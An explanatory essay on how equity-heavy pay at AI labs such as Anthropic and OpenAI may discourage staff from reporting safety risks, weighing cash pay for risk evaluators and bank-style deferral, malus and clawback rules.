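# Designing pay at AI labs so that staff have reason to put safety first

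## How AI lab staff are paid and why it bears on safety

AI labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. They compete for a fairly small pool of researchers and engineers, whom they pay largely in equity, meaning shares in the employer or its parent company, or rights that turn into shares. The value of this equity rises and falls with the company's valuation, which depends heavily on how soon the company can sell its next model. Some of the same employees decide or advise on whether that model is safe enough to release, and they may lose money if they report a serious danger. Most proposals for changing this borrow from older attempts to deal with similar conflicts in banks and on corporate boards.

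### What a pay package contains

Salary is the smaller part of many pay packages. A bonus is a yearly or one-off cash payment on top of salary. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, and the posting described equity as a major part of total pay, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Equity was presumably a major part of researchers' pay too.

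Equity comes in several forms. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise price". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options with an exercise price of $1.30 when he joined in 2024. At a share price of $83, each option carries a gain of $81.70, and the whole grant more than $1.1 billion before tax. Had the share price dropped below $1.30, Rao could have left the options unused. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays no exercise price, so the unit keeps some value as long as the share does. OpenAI formerly granted its own form of equity, the profit participation unit, which gave staff a claim on the company's future profits instead of ordinary shares. Employees could sell the units when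 the company arranged a sale, and in practice treated them much like stock.

Equity vests when it goes from being promised to being the employee's own. A quarter of Rao's options vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. Most of Anthropic's RSUs require four years of service, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that they also could not vest until the company's registration for a stock market listing took effect. Before November 2026, then, anything that threatened the listing also threatened the pay of every RSU holder, and a long safety pause might well have threatened the listing.

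Equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash, even after it vests. Some companies arrange tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. After an initial public offering (IPO), the shares trade on an exchange and staff can sell them to anyone, subject to any limits the company has set.

### Deferral, malus and clawback

Suppose a lab awards an engineer $400,000 in shares for her work in 2027. Under ordinary vesting, a quarter of the shares become hers each year from 2028 to 2031 if she stays. If a model she approved in 2027 does serious harm in 2030, she keeps the shares that have vested and the rest continue to vest.

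Now suppose the lab pays her $200,000 in 2028 and holds the other $200,000 until 2033. Paying part of an award years after the employee earned it is called deferral. If the harm comes to light in 2030, the lab can cut or cancel the half it still holds, which is called malus. If the harm comes to light in 2034, the lab has already paid and must ask for the money back, and perhaps sue for it, which is called clawback. "Forfeiture" covers both, along with any other loss of pay under the terms of an award, and the "trigger" is the event or finding that allows the company to act. Regulators imposed terms like these on senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. Deferral can follow the same schedule as ordinary vesting, but vesting depends only on whether the employee is still there, while deferral gives the company time to learn how the work turned out.

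Anthropic has a narrow clawback policy. The only ground for recovering pay that Financial Express reports is a financial restatement, a correction of accounts the company has already published. On that ground alone, Anthropic could not recover pay if a model helped someone build a weapon but the accounts were accurate. Anthropic also forbids its executives to hedge their shares (to buy a contract that pays out if the price falls) or to pledge them as collateral. These bans keep executives exposed to the share price, which investors tend to like but which is a problem for safety, at least when caution lowers the price.

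Staff who leave the company usually lose any awards that have not vested. Anthropic softened this for its three top executives in October 2026. If it dismisses them without cause, or they resign for good reason, their time-based awards keep vesting for another 12 months. An executive forced out over a safety dispute would therefore have some financial protection.

### The sums at OpenAI and Anthropic

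OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker across a staff of roughly 4,000, or about $6 billion in total, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of figures the company gave investors, which Jacobs cites in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. After adjusting for inflation, the Journal found that this average was 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. Competition explains much of this pay. Meta offered some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people away from OpenAI, which responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions.

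OpenAI also stopped requiring new employees to work six months before any equity vests. Jacobs treats the change as a cost of the competition for staff, but it also bears on safety. A new employee who raises a safety concern in the third month and loses the job over it may now leave with some equity instead of none.

Staff at both companies have turned a good deal of this paper wealth into cash. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares privately over five years. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion of that, in at least eight sales. Anthropic began later and more cautiously. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that its first buyback, in May 2025, let people with at least two years at the company sell up to 20% of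 their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. After a sale, an employee has less money tied to the share price. But the prospect of another sale gives staff a reason to want good news and no delays in the months before it.

Anthropic disclosed much more about its pay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. NDTV Profit reports that the company recorded $1.2 billion of stock compensation for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $286 million in the first half of 2025. These figures exclude restricted stock units (RSUs) because they depended on a stock market listing that did not yet count as probable under accounting rules. As of June 2026, the company had another $26.8 billion of stock compensation expense still to record, including $23.7 billion for RSUs.

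Accounting charges are based on what an award was worth around the time it was granted, so they lag far behind its market value. On 30 September, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, at an average exercise price of $2.91, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The reported value of executive pay lags in the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received a package valued at $17.96 million for 2025, including $654,167 in salary and about $13.3 million in RSUs and options. The 1,717,000 RSUs in that package were worth $30.3 million by the end of the year and would be worth about $142 million at the listing price.

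Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. International Business Times reports that CNBC put the employees' combined stake at about $232 billion at that price, an average of $44 million for each of some 5,300 people. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because people who joined early, when exercise prices were under a dollar, hold far more than recent hires. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each, 2,800 more than $10 million and 5,100 more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra gives a lower estimate of about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million. Sacra counts only vested equity and assumes a somewhat lower valuation, which would explain part of the gap. Both firms' estimates come from models, because the filing does not show what individuals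 hold.

Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results in early 2027. From then on, Mint reports, most of them must use a 10b5-1 plan, named after the US securities rule that allows it. The employee commits in writing to a number of shares, a price and a date, and cannot change these in response to later news. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. Other large technology companies generally keep such plans for senior executives.

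The seven founders face a longer wait. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they can transfer up to 29% of their holdings from about mid-2027, and must hold the rest until the company reports its third-quarter results or a year has passed since the prospectus, whichever comes first. However, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), each founder arranged to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering itself. At $83 a share, that is about $280 million each.

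### What a safety finding can cost

Suppose an employee holds $6 million of equity. Four years of OpenAI's average award would be worth that much if the share price didn't rise, and the average holding at Anthropic is well above it. She finds a dangerous flaw in a model about to launch. If she reports it, the company will delay the launch and its valuation will fall by 10%. Her equity will then lose $600,000 in value, more than three times the top salary in that 2024 job posting.

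The example assumes that her report decides the matter, though in practice several people usually weigh in. It also assumes that she still holds all $6 million when the price falls, and that the fall lasts. If the price recovers before she wants to sell, she has lost nothing. Finally, it assumes that the value of her equity changes in proportion to the share price, which is true of RSUs and nearly true of old options. A fall from $83 to $74.70 removes about 10% of the gain on options with an exercise price of $2.91, but 64% of the gain on options with an exercise price of $70. Recent hires who hold options may therefore have proportionally more to lose from a delay than longer-serving staff do.

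The example's most important assumption is that the delay would lower the share price. Investors could instead read a delay as a sign of competence, or as a disaster avoided, and Anthropic's shares have not traded for long enough to show how they would react. A 10% move would also not be unusual. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, a drop of 13% within hours, and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports a further fall of as much as 10% before trading opened the next morning. People used to swings of that size may pay little attention to another. Still, a loss that an employee can foresee, and would bring on herself by speaking up, is different from ordinary market movement.

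Staying silent could also cost her money, because the flawed model may cause an incident after launch. Suppose an incident would halve the valuation and cost her $3 million. If she thinks the chance of one is 20%, her expected loss from silence is $600,000, the same as the cost of reporting. Below 20%, she is better off financially saying nothing. That threshold is disturbingly high for a flaw that could hurt a great many people, and it doesn't reflect the harm to them, since she can lose at most her $6 million in equity.

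Anthropic's sale rules change this calculation. Suppose she sold her 10% on the first day and the price has stayed level. She now holds $5.4 million, and a delay costs her $540,000. If the incident comes only after she has sold the next 35%, she will hold $3.3 million at that point and lose $1.65 million, so her break-even chance rises to about 33%. Because she can sell early, she stands to lose less from harm that arrives late. The trading plans partly offset this, since an employee who privately learns of a flaw cannot rush to sell before everyone else hears of it.

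Anthropic staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company donates three more for each share pledged, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter and get a one-for-one match. A pledge reduces the donor's personal stake in the share price, but it may reduce their interest in a high price by less, because a lower price also means less money for the charity.

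Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees elect a majority of the board. Outside directors, however, will receive $325,000 a year in RSUs, and employees will receive a special class of share that carries votes on certain limited matters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, people with very large stakes in the share price can override trustees who have none.

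Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Whether or not he is right, the promise does not change what a delay would cost the people who have to recommend one.

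Five proposals aim to give staff more reason to put safety first. The first would pay staff, or at least the risk evaluators who judge whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release, in cash or diversified assets, so that a delay costs them little or nothing. The second would defer a large part of pay for years, as the bank rules do, and cancel or recover it after a safety failure. The third is debt-like pay, a fixed sum that does not grow with the company's valuation and that staff lose if the firm fails or a defined harm occurs. The fourth, a response to OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, would prevent the company from taking equity away from staff who report risks, and would pay for reports that prove sound. The fifth would pay bonuses for safety work itself. Sceptics doubt that any of these would do much, since competition between labs and staff's own convictions may matter more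 than the terms of their pay.

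## The case for paying staff in cash or diversified assets

Adam Scholl made the simplest version of this proposal in a short 2024 post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. He argued that, because labs pay so much in equity, roughly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm risks "personally losing huge sums of money" by doing so. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and said labs could avoid it simply by paying risk evaluators in cash. He saw this as one of the basics that labs might need to get right even if making AI safe turned out to be technically easy.

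In the earlier example, reporting a flaw cost an employee $600,000. If the lab had paid her in cash, reporting it would have cost her nothing, but she would also have had no financial reason to speak up, because she would no longer lose $3 million if the flaw caused an incident. A reader of Scholl's post similarly argued that people who receive their money up front no longer have a stake in how things turn out. Cash therefore makes an evaluator financially neutral and leaves the decision to her judgement and conscience. A lab should arguably want that neutrality in someone whose job is to estimate a risk accurately.

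When asked whom he meant by risk evaluators, Scholl named company leadership, safety staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). Another reader wanted to remove equity from all technical, policy and strategy staff, so that many more people could assess a danger without a financial reason to play it down. This broader proposal has some merit because evaluators rarely make the final decision. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) values the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders at nearly $150 billion. If a delay took 10% off the share price, the founders would together lose about $15 billion, regardless of how the company paid the person who recommended the delay.

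### Whether a warning should cost something

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who made a similar suggestion before Scholl, described the best objection he knew of. If an evaluator has as much equity as her colleagues, a warning that stops a launch costs her money, so they may be more likely to believe her. Economists call this a costly signal.

The objection is partly right, but it leaves out the warnings that people don't give. Suppose two evaluators each hold $6 million of equity. One thinks a flaw could be catastrophic, so she reports it and loses $600,000, and her colleagues can see that she means it. The other is worried about a different flaw, but not enough to accept a similar loss, and keeps quiet. The company hears about only one flaw and may well take the second evaluator's silence as a sign of safety. Equity makes warnings more credible but rarer, which helps only if false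 alarms are a bigger problem than unreported flaws.

Scholl thought the objection had things backwards. In Scholl's view, an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then respond to that level of risk, preferably in a way it had decided in advance. If the response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or on what the warning cost her, the company's risk management is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't expect labs' risk management to work this well. He still favoured cash. He would be happy with equity if he were confident that every evaluator was incorruptible and altruistic, but what he knew of the labs didn't give him that confidence.

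The audience may also matter. Colleagues may be more easily persuaded by an evaluator with equity, who can say that a delay will hurt her too. Outsiders will probably find an evaluator without equity easier to believe. They find it hard to tell what is in a lab's interest, and many already dismiss warnings about human extinction as marketing.

To prevent a similar conflict of interest, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has long barred an audit firm, the people who work on an audit and their immediate families from owning any shares in the client. The ban goes further than Scholl's proposal because it covers family members and shares that a person already owns. An accountant who holds shares in a company has to sell them before she can join its audit. At Anthropic, where staff already hold so much equity, a rule that changed only future pay would leave most of the conflict in place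 for years. The comparison is imperfect because auditors work for a separate firm with many clients and apply detailed written standards, while an evaluator works for the company she is judging, often without an agreed standard for what counts as safe.

Greenblatt also reported a worry that separate pay could make evaluators look like members of a rival "AI safety" camp. If they are instead ordinary employees on ordinary terms, colleagues feel some loyalty to them and may accept an expensive decision more easily. Bank rules create a similar separation by requiring banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the businesses they oversee. A lab could avoid the problem by paying all its technical staff in cash, but that costs far more.

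### The cost in cash

One reader of Scholl's post estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing $600,000 of equity with cash for 1,000 such people would cost $600 million a year. Another reader replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. Doing the same for 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year.

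OpenAI's stock pay totals about $6 billion, so cash for 50 evaluators would cost 0.5% of that and cash for 1,000 staff 10%. Pay has risen since that 2024 estimate, though. At OpenAI's more recent average of $1.5 million in stock per worker, those costs would be $75 million and $1.5 billion a year. Stock still seems to make up about two-thirds of pay, at least in OpenAI's London office. According to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, the office's 110 employees received an average of about £791,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares for 2025.

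In 2024 it was reasonable to ask where the cash would come from. OpenAI was reportedly losing $5 billion a year, though Scholl's readers pointed out that a successful company can sell shares to investors and use the money to pay its staff. This is less of a concern now. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company itself raised about $79.4 billion from the listing.

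The evaluators themselves could bear a larger cost. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that current and former Anthropic staff and other holders sold about 180 million shares in an April 2026 tender offer at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total. The shares listed at $83 seven months later, so someone who sold $600,000 of shares in April would have had about $1.9 million by waiting. People who expect growth like that will not consider $600,000 in cash a fair swap for $600,000 in shares, and the best of them may take a job elsewhere in the lab that still comes with equity. The lab might have to pay a premium, but even at one and a half times the value of the equity, 50 evaluators at the 2024 rate would cost only $45 million a year.

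Buying out the shares that 50 evaluators already hold would cost about $2.2 billion if each had the average Anthropic stake of $44 million. That is less than half of what holders sold in the April sale.

The lab would also have to write down who counts as an evaluator. One of Scholl's readers thought this worth doing anyway, but warned that separate pay would make people more reluctant to move into or out of the role. An engineer who spends two years on evaluations while the share price triples gives up a large gain.

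### Equity and the cost of a pause

Evaluators can recommend a pause, but other staff can make it much harder for a lab to go through with one. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* explains how this might happen with conditional pauses, in which a lab stops work on more capable models when it reaches an agreed level of danger. Its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the labs govern themselves, so the argument rests on general reasoning about what staff would want.

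A sudden pause would leave many of the people who train new models with little to do, and some might lose their jobs. They tend to have high status and long tenure, so they can rally their colleagues or take what they know to a rival. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A lab that expects a similar revolt has a strong reason never to pause. If it pauses anyway, skilled staff may leave for competitors that have not paused, which would bring more companies closer to dangerous capabilities.

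A reply to the essay pointed out that equity makes this worse, because a claim on future profits loses much of its value when work on new capabilities stops. If a long pause halved Anthropic's listing price, its employees' stakes would fall by about $116 billion. The reply called for labs to pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value through a pause, and another reader suggested buying back the shares they already hold. The essay itself proposes warning staff early (perhaps through an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause), giving them other projects, and offering paid time off that could last several years if necessary. It also proposes that labs agree on pauses with one another. Anthropic seems to agree with that last proposal, since Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that it will not slow down on its own.

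Paying staff in cash probably does less to support a pause than to protect an evaluator's judgement. Staff paid in cash don't lose money if a pause lowers the value of the lab's shares, but unvested equity also keeps many people at a company. An engineer with nothing left to vest can leave more easily for a rival whose shares are still rising. The lab could promise extra cash to those who stay until the pause ends. Paid leave would also help, because employees on leave normally can't work for a competitor unless they resign. At $850,000 each, a year's leave for 1,000 people would cost $850 million, which a lab with Anthropic's reserves could afford.

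One critic of the essay replied that a lab would spend its reserves while giving up its lead. The critic argued that talent is scarce only because few people have had access to large computing clusters, that tens of thousands of newcomers could learn the work, and that AI systems might take over much of it. The last point is stronger now than when the essay appeared, since Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Keeping staff away from rivals may therefore gain less time than the essay assumes. Cash and paid leave could still make it easier for managers to call a pause, which seems the better reason to offer them.

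### Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. Announcing the move, he wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its equity lose value. Scholl asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl thought someone in that job should first make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe.

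Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Money could bias what he believed about a risk, or it could give him interests that differed from the world's. He thought the problem was greatest among leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. Refusing equity would do much to resolve his own conflict, and would let outsiders see that he was free of it. But he wouldn't turn down that much money casually. He could give a lot of it away, and he also valued financial security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the ability to help his family. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep thinking, and give it up later if his role or his view of the matter changed.

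Carlsmith's answer is candid. Unlike some Anthropic staff, he did not claim that equity would leave his judgement unaffected. The weak point is his plan to reconsider later, because if the shares rise, he will have more money at stake when he decides whether to give them up.

Carlsmith also separated four questions about general practice that are easily confused in arguments about equity. Should anyone at a frontier lab hold equity? If so, should safety staff at least receive cash instead, with total pay comparable to everyone else's? If labs do neither, should they pay safety staff substantially less? And if labs change nothing, should safety staff feel pressure to give up their equity voluntarily? Lower pay or voluntary sacrifice would make safety work less attractive to strong researchers who care about both safety and money, and Carlsmith suspects there are many. Paying safety staff in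 cash, with comparable total pay, largely avoids that problem.

He also noted that cash pay creates its own conflict of interest, since an employee may keep quiet to protect her salary. An evaluator who earns $900,000 a year in cash has plenty to lose by annoying her manager. Auditors have had the same problem. Arthur Andersen's auditors could not own shares in the energy company Enron, but the firm earned about $52 million in fees from Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that later proved badly misleading. Paying an evaluator in cash makes her less dependent on the share price, but she still depends just as much on her employer. A long fixed contract would reduce that dependence, as would severance pay that the lab owes her however she leaves.

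### What other arrangements leave in place

A lab could pay evaluators in index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies. If 2% of a fund is in the employer's shares, an evaluator with $6 million in the fund loses only $12,000 when those shares fall by 10%. The fund protects her much less if the whole industry has to slow down. Microsoft and Nvidia are among the three largest companies in the S&P 500 index of big US companies, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*, and both have invested in Anthropic. If a third of the fund is in companies that depend heavily on AI, and an industry-wide pause cuts their value by 10%, she loses $200,000. The auditor rules allow small stakes in diversified funds that hold a client's shares, which is sensible when the worry is a single company. For AI evaluators, a fund that leaves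 out AI companies would be better, and government bonds would be simpler still. Scholl suggested that people with influence over risk assessment should ideally sell their other AI-related shares as well, though he thought their own employer's shares mattered much more.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds. This works poorly for an evaluator who puts in $6 million of her employer's shares, because she knows what went in. Until she hears that the trustee has sold them, she has the same reason to want a high share price.

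The pre-set selling plans that most Anthropic staff must use have a similar gap, since a plan protects an employee's judgement only after her shares are sold. She also cannot sell unvested shares. If $4.5 million of her $6 million is unvested and she sells the rest, a 10% fall still costs her $450,000. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that Anthropic's outstanding RSUs cover 1.03 billion shares, worth about $85 billion at the listing price, and that staff had not yet met the service condition for them when the company listed. Only the company can remove the exposure from unvested RSUs, by replacing them with cash.

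Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's own stake in the company, but a company match can give her more reason to protect the share price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, and cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock. Suppose a long-serving employee irrevocably pledges half of her $6 million in shares and Anthropic adds three shares for each one she gives. She keeps $3 million, and the charity is due $12 million in shares. If a delay then lowers the share price by 10%, she loses $300,000 and the charity loses $1.2 million. If she cares about the charity's money as much as her own, that is a $1.5 million loss to her, two and a half times the $600,000 she would have lost without the pledge. The charity could end its exposure by selling the shares as soon as they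 arrive, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but these pledges are revocable and not legally binding. Canelakes cites a valuation of $112 billion for the pledged shares at the listing price, which would leave the founders about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Even if they keep their word, a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $400 million. They could sell or give away much more without giving up control. According to Mint, a founder can dispose of up to 98% of the stock held at the listing before losing a vote in the special share that controls 50.1% of votes on most matters.

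Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also employ its own evaluator. One critic of the company's governance has suggested a member of the safety research staff who would report to the trust, hold no equity and be protected from dismissal by Anthropic. This would protect both her salary and her judgement, and would cost very little for one person. But she would still depend on colleagues with equity to show her what they had found, and the executives who decide whether to launch would still have billions at stake.

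## The case for long deferral, malus and clawback on the bank model

Cash pay for risk evaluators leaves out the executives who decide whether to launch. Long deferral would cover them too. A lab would hold back much of the pay of everyone with real influence over a launch, wait several years to see what happened, and cancel that pay if things went badly.

The argument comes from banking, where profits from a risk often show early and losses late. Suppose a banker lends $500 million to risky borrowers. In the first year the loans earn the bank $20 million, and it pays her a $1 million bonus. In the third year many of the borrowers default and the bank loses $100 million, but she keeps the bonus. A cautious colleague who turned those borrowers away earned less in the first year and may have missed a promotion. A bank that pays on first-year profit can't tell good lending from reckless lending,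 and may well pay more for the reckless kind. Waiting until the third year to set the bonus lets the bank see the difference.

AI labs also make money early. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year before, according to Mint, and its staff have already begun to sell their shares. Harm may take much longer to appear. A lab might learn years after a launch that someone had used the model to design a weapon, and by then the people who approved the launch could have sold most of their shares. The losses could also be far larger than a bank's, and most would fall on people who never owned shares in the lab. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company told investors the damages from such an incident could be too large to insure.

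One weakness of the comparison with banks is that a bad loan eventually shows up as a number in the bank's accounts, whereas a lab would have to decide for itself what counts as a safety failure.

### The international standards of 2009

The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies. In April 2009 it published principles for bankers' pay. One, as its *Compensation Practices* summarises it, was that pay should be sensitive to the time horizon of risks. That September, its *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) added numerical standards for senior executives and other employees whose actions can materially change the firm's risk, whom later rules call material risk takers.

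Under these standards, a bank should defer 40 to 60% of such a person's variable pay (bonuses and share awards), and more, for instance above 60%, for the most senior and best-paid people. The deferral should last at least three years, and the deferred pay should vest no faster than in equal yearly instalments. More than half of variable pay should come in shares or something similar, which the employee must then keep for a time. If the bank or the person's line of business does badly during the deferral period, the bank should cut the instalments it still holds. (The standards call this "clawback", but it is malus in the sense used here.) Staff should also promise not to hedge, since a banker who insures her bonus against forfeiture loses nothing if it is forfeited.

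The standards set separate rules for risk and compliance staff. A bank should set their pay independently of the businesses they oversee, so that a compliance officer does not earn more because the traders she checks had a good year. Their pay should be high enough to attract good people and depend mainly on how well they do their own job.

None of this was law until individual countries made it so, and they have done so very unevenly.

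### The EU rules, and what happens to a $1 million award

The EU put the standards into its Capital Requirements Directive, which binds banks throughout the bloc. A bank must defer at least 40% of a material risk taker's variable pay, and at least 60% when the amount is particularly high. The minimum deferral is now four to five years, up from three to five before 2021, according to Mercer's *EU financial regulator updates sound remuneration guidelines* (2021). For senior managers of large banks, the minimum is five years. At least half of variable pay must be in shares or similar instruments, and all of it must be open to malus or clawback. The bank must write down the triggers in advance, and they must cover people who took part in conduct that caused significant losses or who fell short of regulators' standards of fitness and propriety.

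Detailed guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, add further provisions, including a holding period for shares after they vest and mostly fixed pay for control staff. Its *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD* lists the 2021 version as still applicable.

Suppose a large EU bank awards a senior manager $1 million in March 2027 for her work in 2026. The bank pays $400,000 straight away, half in cash and half in shares that she cannot sell for a year. It defers the other $600,000 and releases $120,000 each March from 2028 to 2032, again half in cash and half in shares that she must hold for another year.

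In autumn 2029, in the third year of the deferral, large losses appear on loans she approved. The bank opens an investigation and freezes the instalment due the following March. The board's remuneration committee, which oversees pay, finds that she overruled the risk team and cancels all the deferred pay the bank still holds.

| March | Due under the schedule | What she receives | Received so far |
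|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 2028 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $520,000 |
| 2029 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $640,000 |
| 2030 | $120,000 | $0 | $640,000 |
| 2031 | $120,000 | $0 | $640,000 |
| 2032 | $120,000 | $0 | $640,000 |

Malus costs her $360,000, a little over a third of the award. If the committee thought she was only partly to blame, it could cancel half of that and pay her $60,000 a year until 2032. The bank would have to use clawback to recover any of the $640,000 she has already received.

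The table assumes a steady share price. If the losses also halved the price, she would lose $30,000 on the $60,000 of vested shares she still held, even if she had sold every share as soon as the rules allowed. Without malus, she would lose another $90,000 on her unvested shares, or $120,000 in all. Malus therefore roughly triples what the failure costs her.

The EU also limits variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree, so this manager must have fixed pay of at least $500,000. That limit would rule out the usual package at an AI lab. With his 2025 salary of $654,167, Dario Amodei could have received at most about $1.3 million in equity, and he received roughly ten times that.

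### The UK rules

The UK had stricter rules than the EU but relaxed them in October 2025. Before then, a bank had to defer some senior managers' bonuses for seven years, with nothing vesting before the third. Shares then had to be held for another six to 12 months, so ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers' Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) describes the old period as effectively eight years. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum to four years for every material risk taker, let the money vest in equal instalments from the start, and dropped the holding period for deferred shares. The regulators wanted UK rules closer to those of other countries so that UK banks could compete for staff.

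Banks may now also defer less. They must hold back at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above it. On a £1 million bonus that comes to £468,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rules. If a failure is discovered three and a half years after the award, a bank following the old rules for those senior managers would have paid out one instalment of £120,000 and would still hold £480,000. Under the new minimum it would hold £117,000.

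The Prudential Regulation Authority justified four years by citing its own analysis of how long bad outcomes take to surface. About 70% surfaced within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three, which supports four years over three. But deferred pay is released in instalments, so a bank that follows the new minimum has at most a quarter of it left to cancel after the third year, when more than half of the bad outcomes surfaced.

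The regulators have three answers to this. They expect banks to freeze all vesting for anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut. They also let banks cut awards from other years. A banker who receives £1 million every year has about £1.17 million outstanding just after each new award, so she can still lose a lot through malus if she stays, though much less if she has left. Finally, the UK has unusually long clawback periods. Rules introduced in 2015 let a bank reclaim a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it, and a later change extended this to ten years for senior managers still under investigation at the end of the seven. Clawback covers more of the late failures, but the bank has to recover the money from someone who may have spent it.

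The 2025 reform also requires banks to consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain after a bad outcome. An AI lab would need a similar rule, or it could apply malus to the engineer who signed the test report but not to the executive who set the launch date.

The law firm A&O Shearman points out that banks may apply the shorter deferral to unvested awards from earlier years. Some bankers who took risks expecting to wait seven years can therefore be paid sooner, so the strength of a long deferral depends on who is allowed to shorten it.

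### The unfinished US rule

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Section 956 gave six agencies until April 2011 to write joint rules against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies published a proposal that month and later a revised one, the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016). According to Guerdon Associates' *US slowly moves to comply with international banker incentives*, the revised proposal would have made the largest banks defer 60% of executives' incentive pay for at least four years, and the next tier 50% for three.

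Four of the six agencies proposed the rule again in 2024. Venable's *Irregular Time* (2024) explains that the proposal could not be published in the Federal Register for formal comment because the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four, withdrew the proposal in March 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), and The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) reports that the SEC has moved the rule to its long-term agenda. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025), an audit for Congress, urged all six agencies to finish the rule. They agreed, but by March 2026 none had a new proposal, and the SEC had told GAO that it considered its part done.

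US banks have guidance from 2010, available on GovInfo, that sets out principles instead of percentages. By 2011, senior executives at the large banks that the Federal Reserve reviewed had more than 60% of their incentive pay deferred on average, so banks changed their practice without a binding rule. The guidance also says that pay that works well for shareholders may still fail to keep a bank safe, so regulators can't leave the matter to shareholders alone. An AI lab's investors may likewise accept a risk whose harm would fall mostly on other people.

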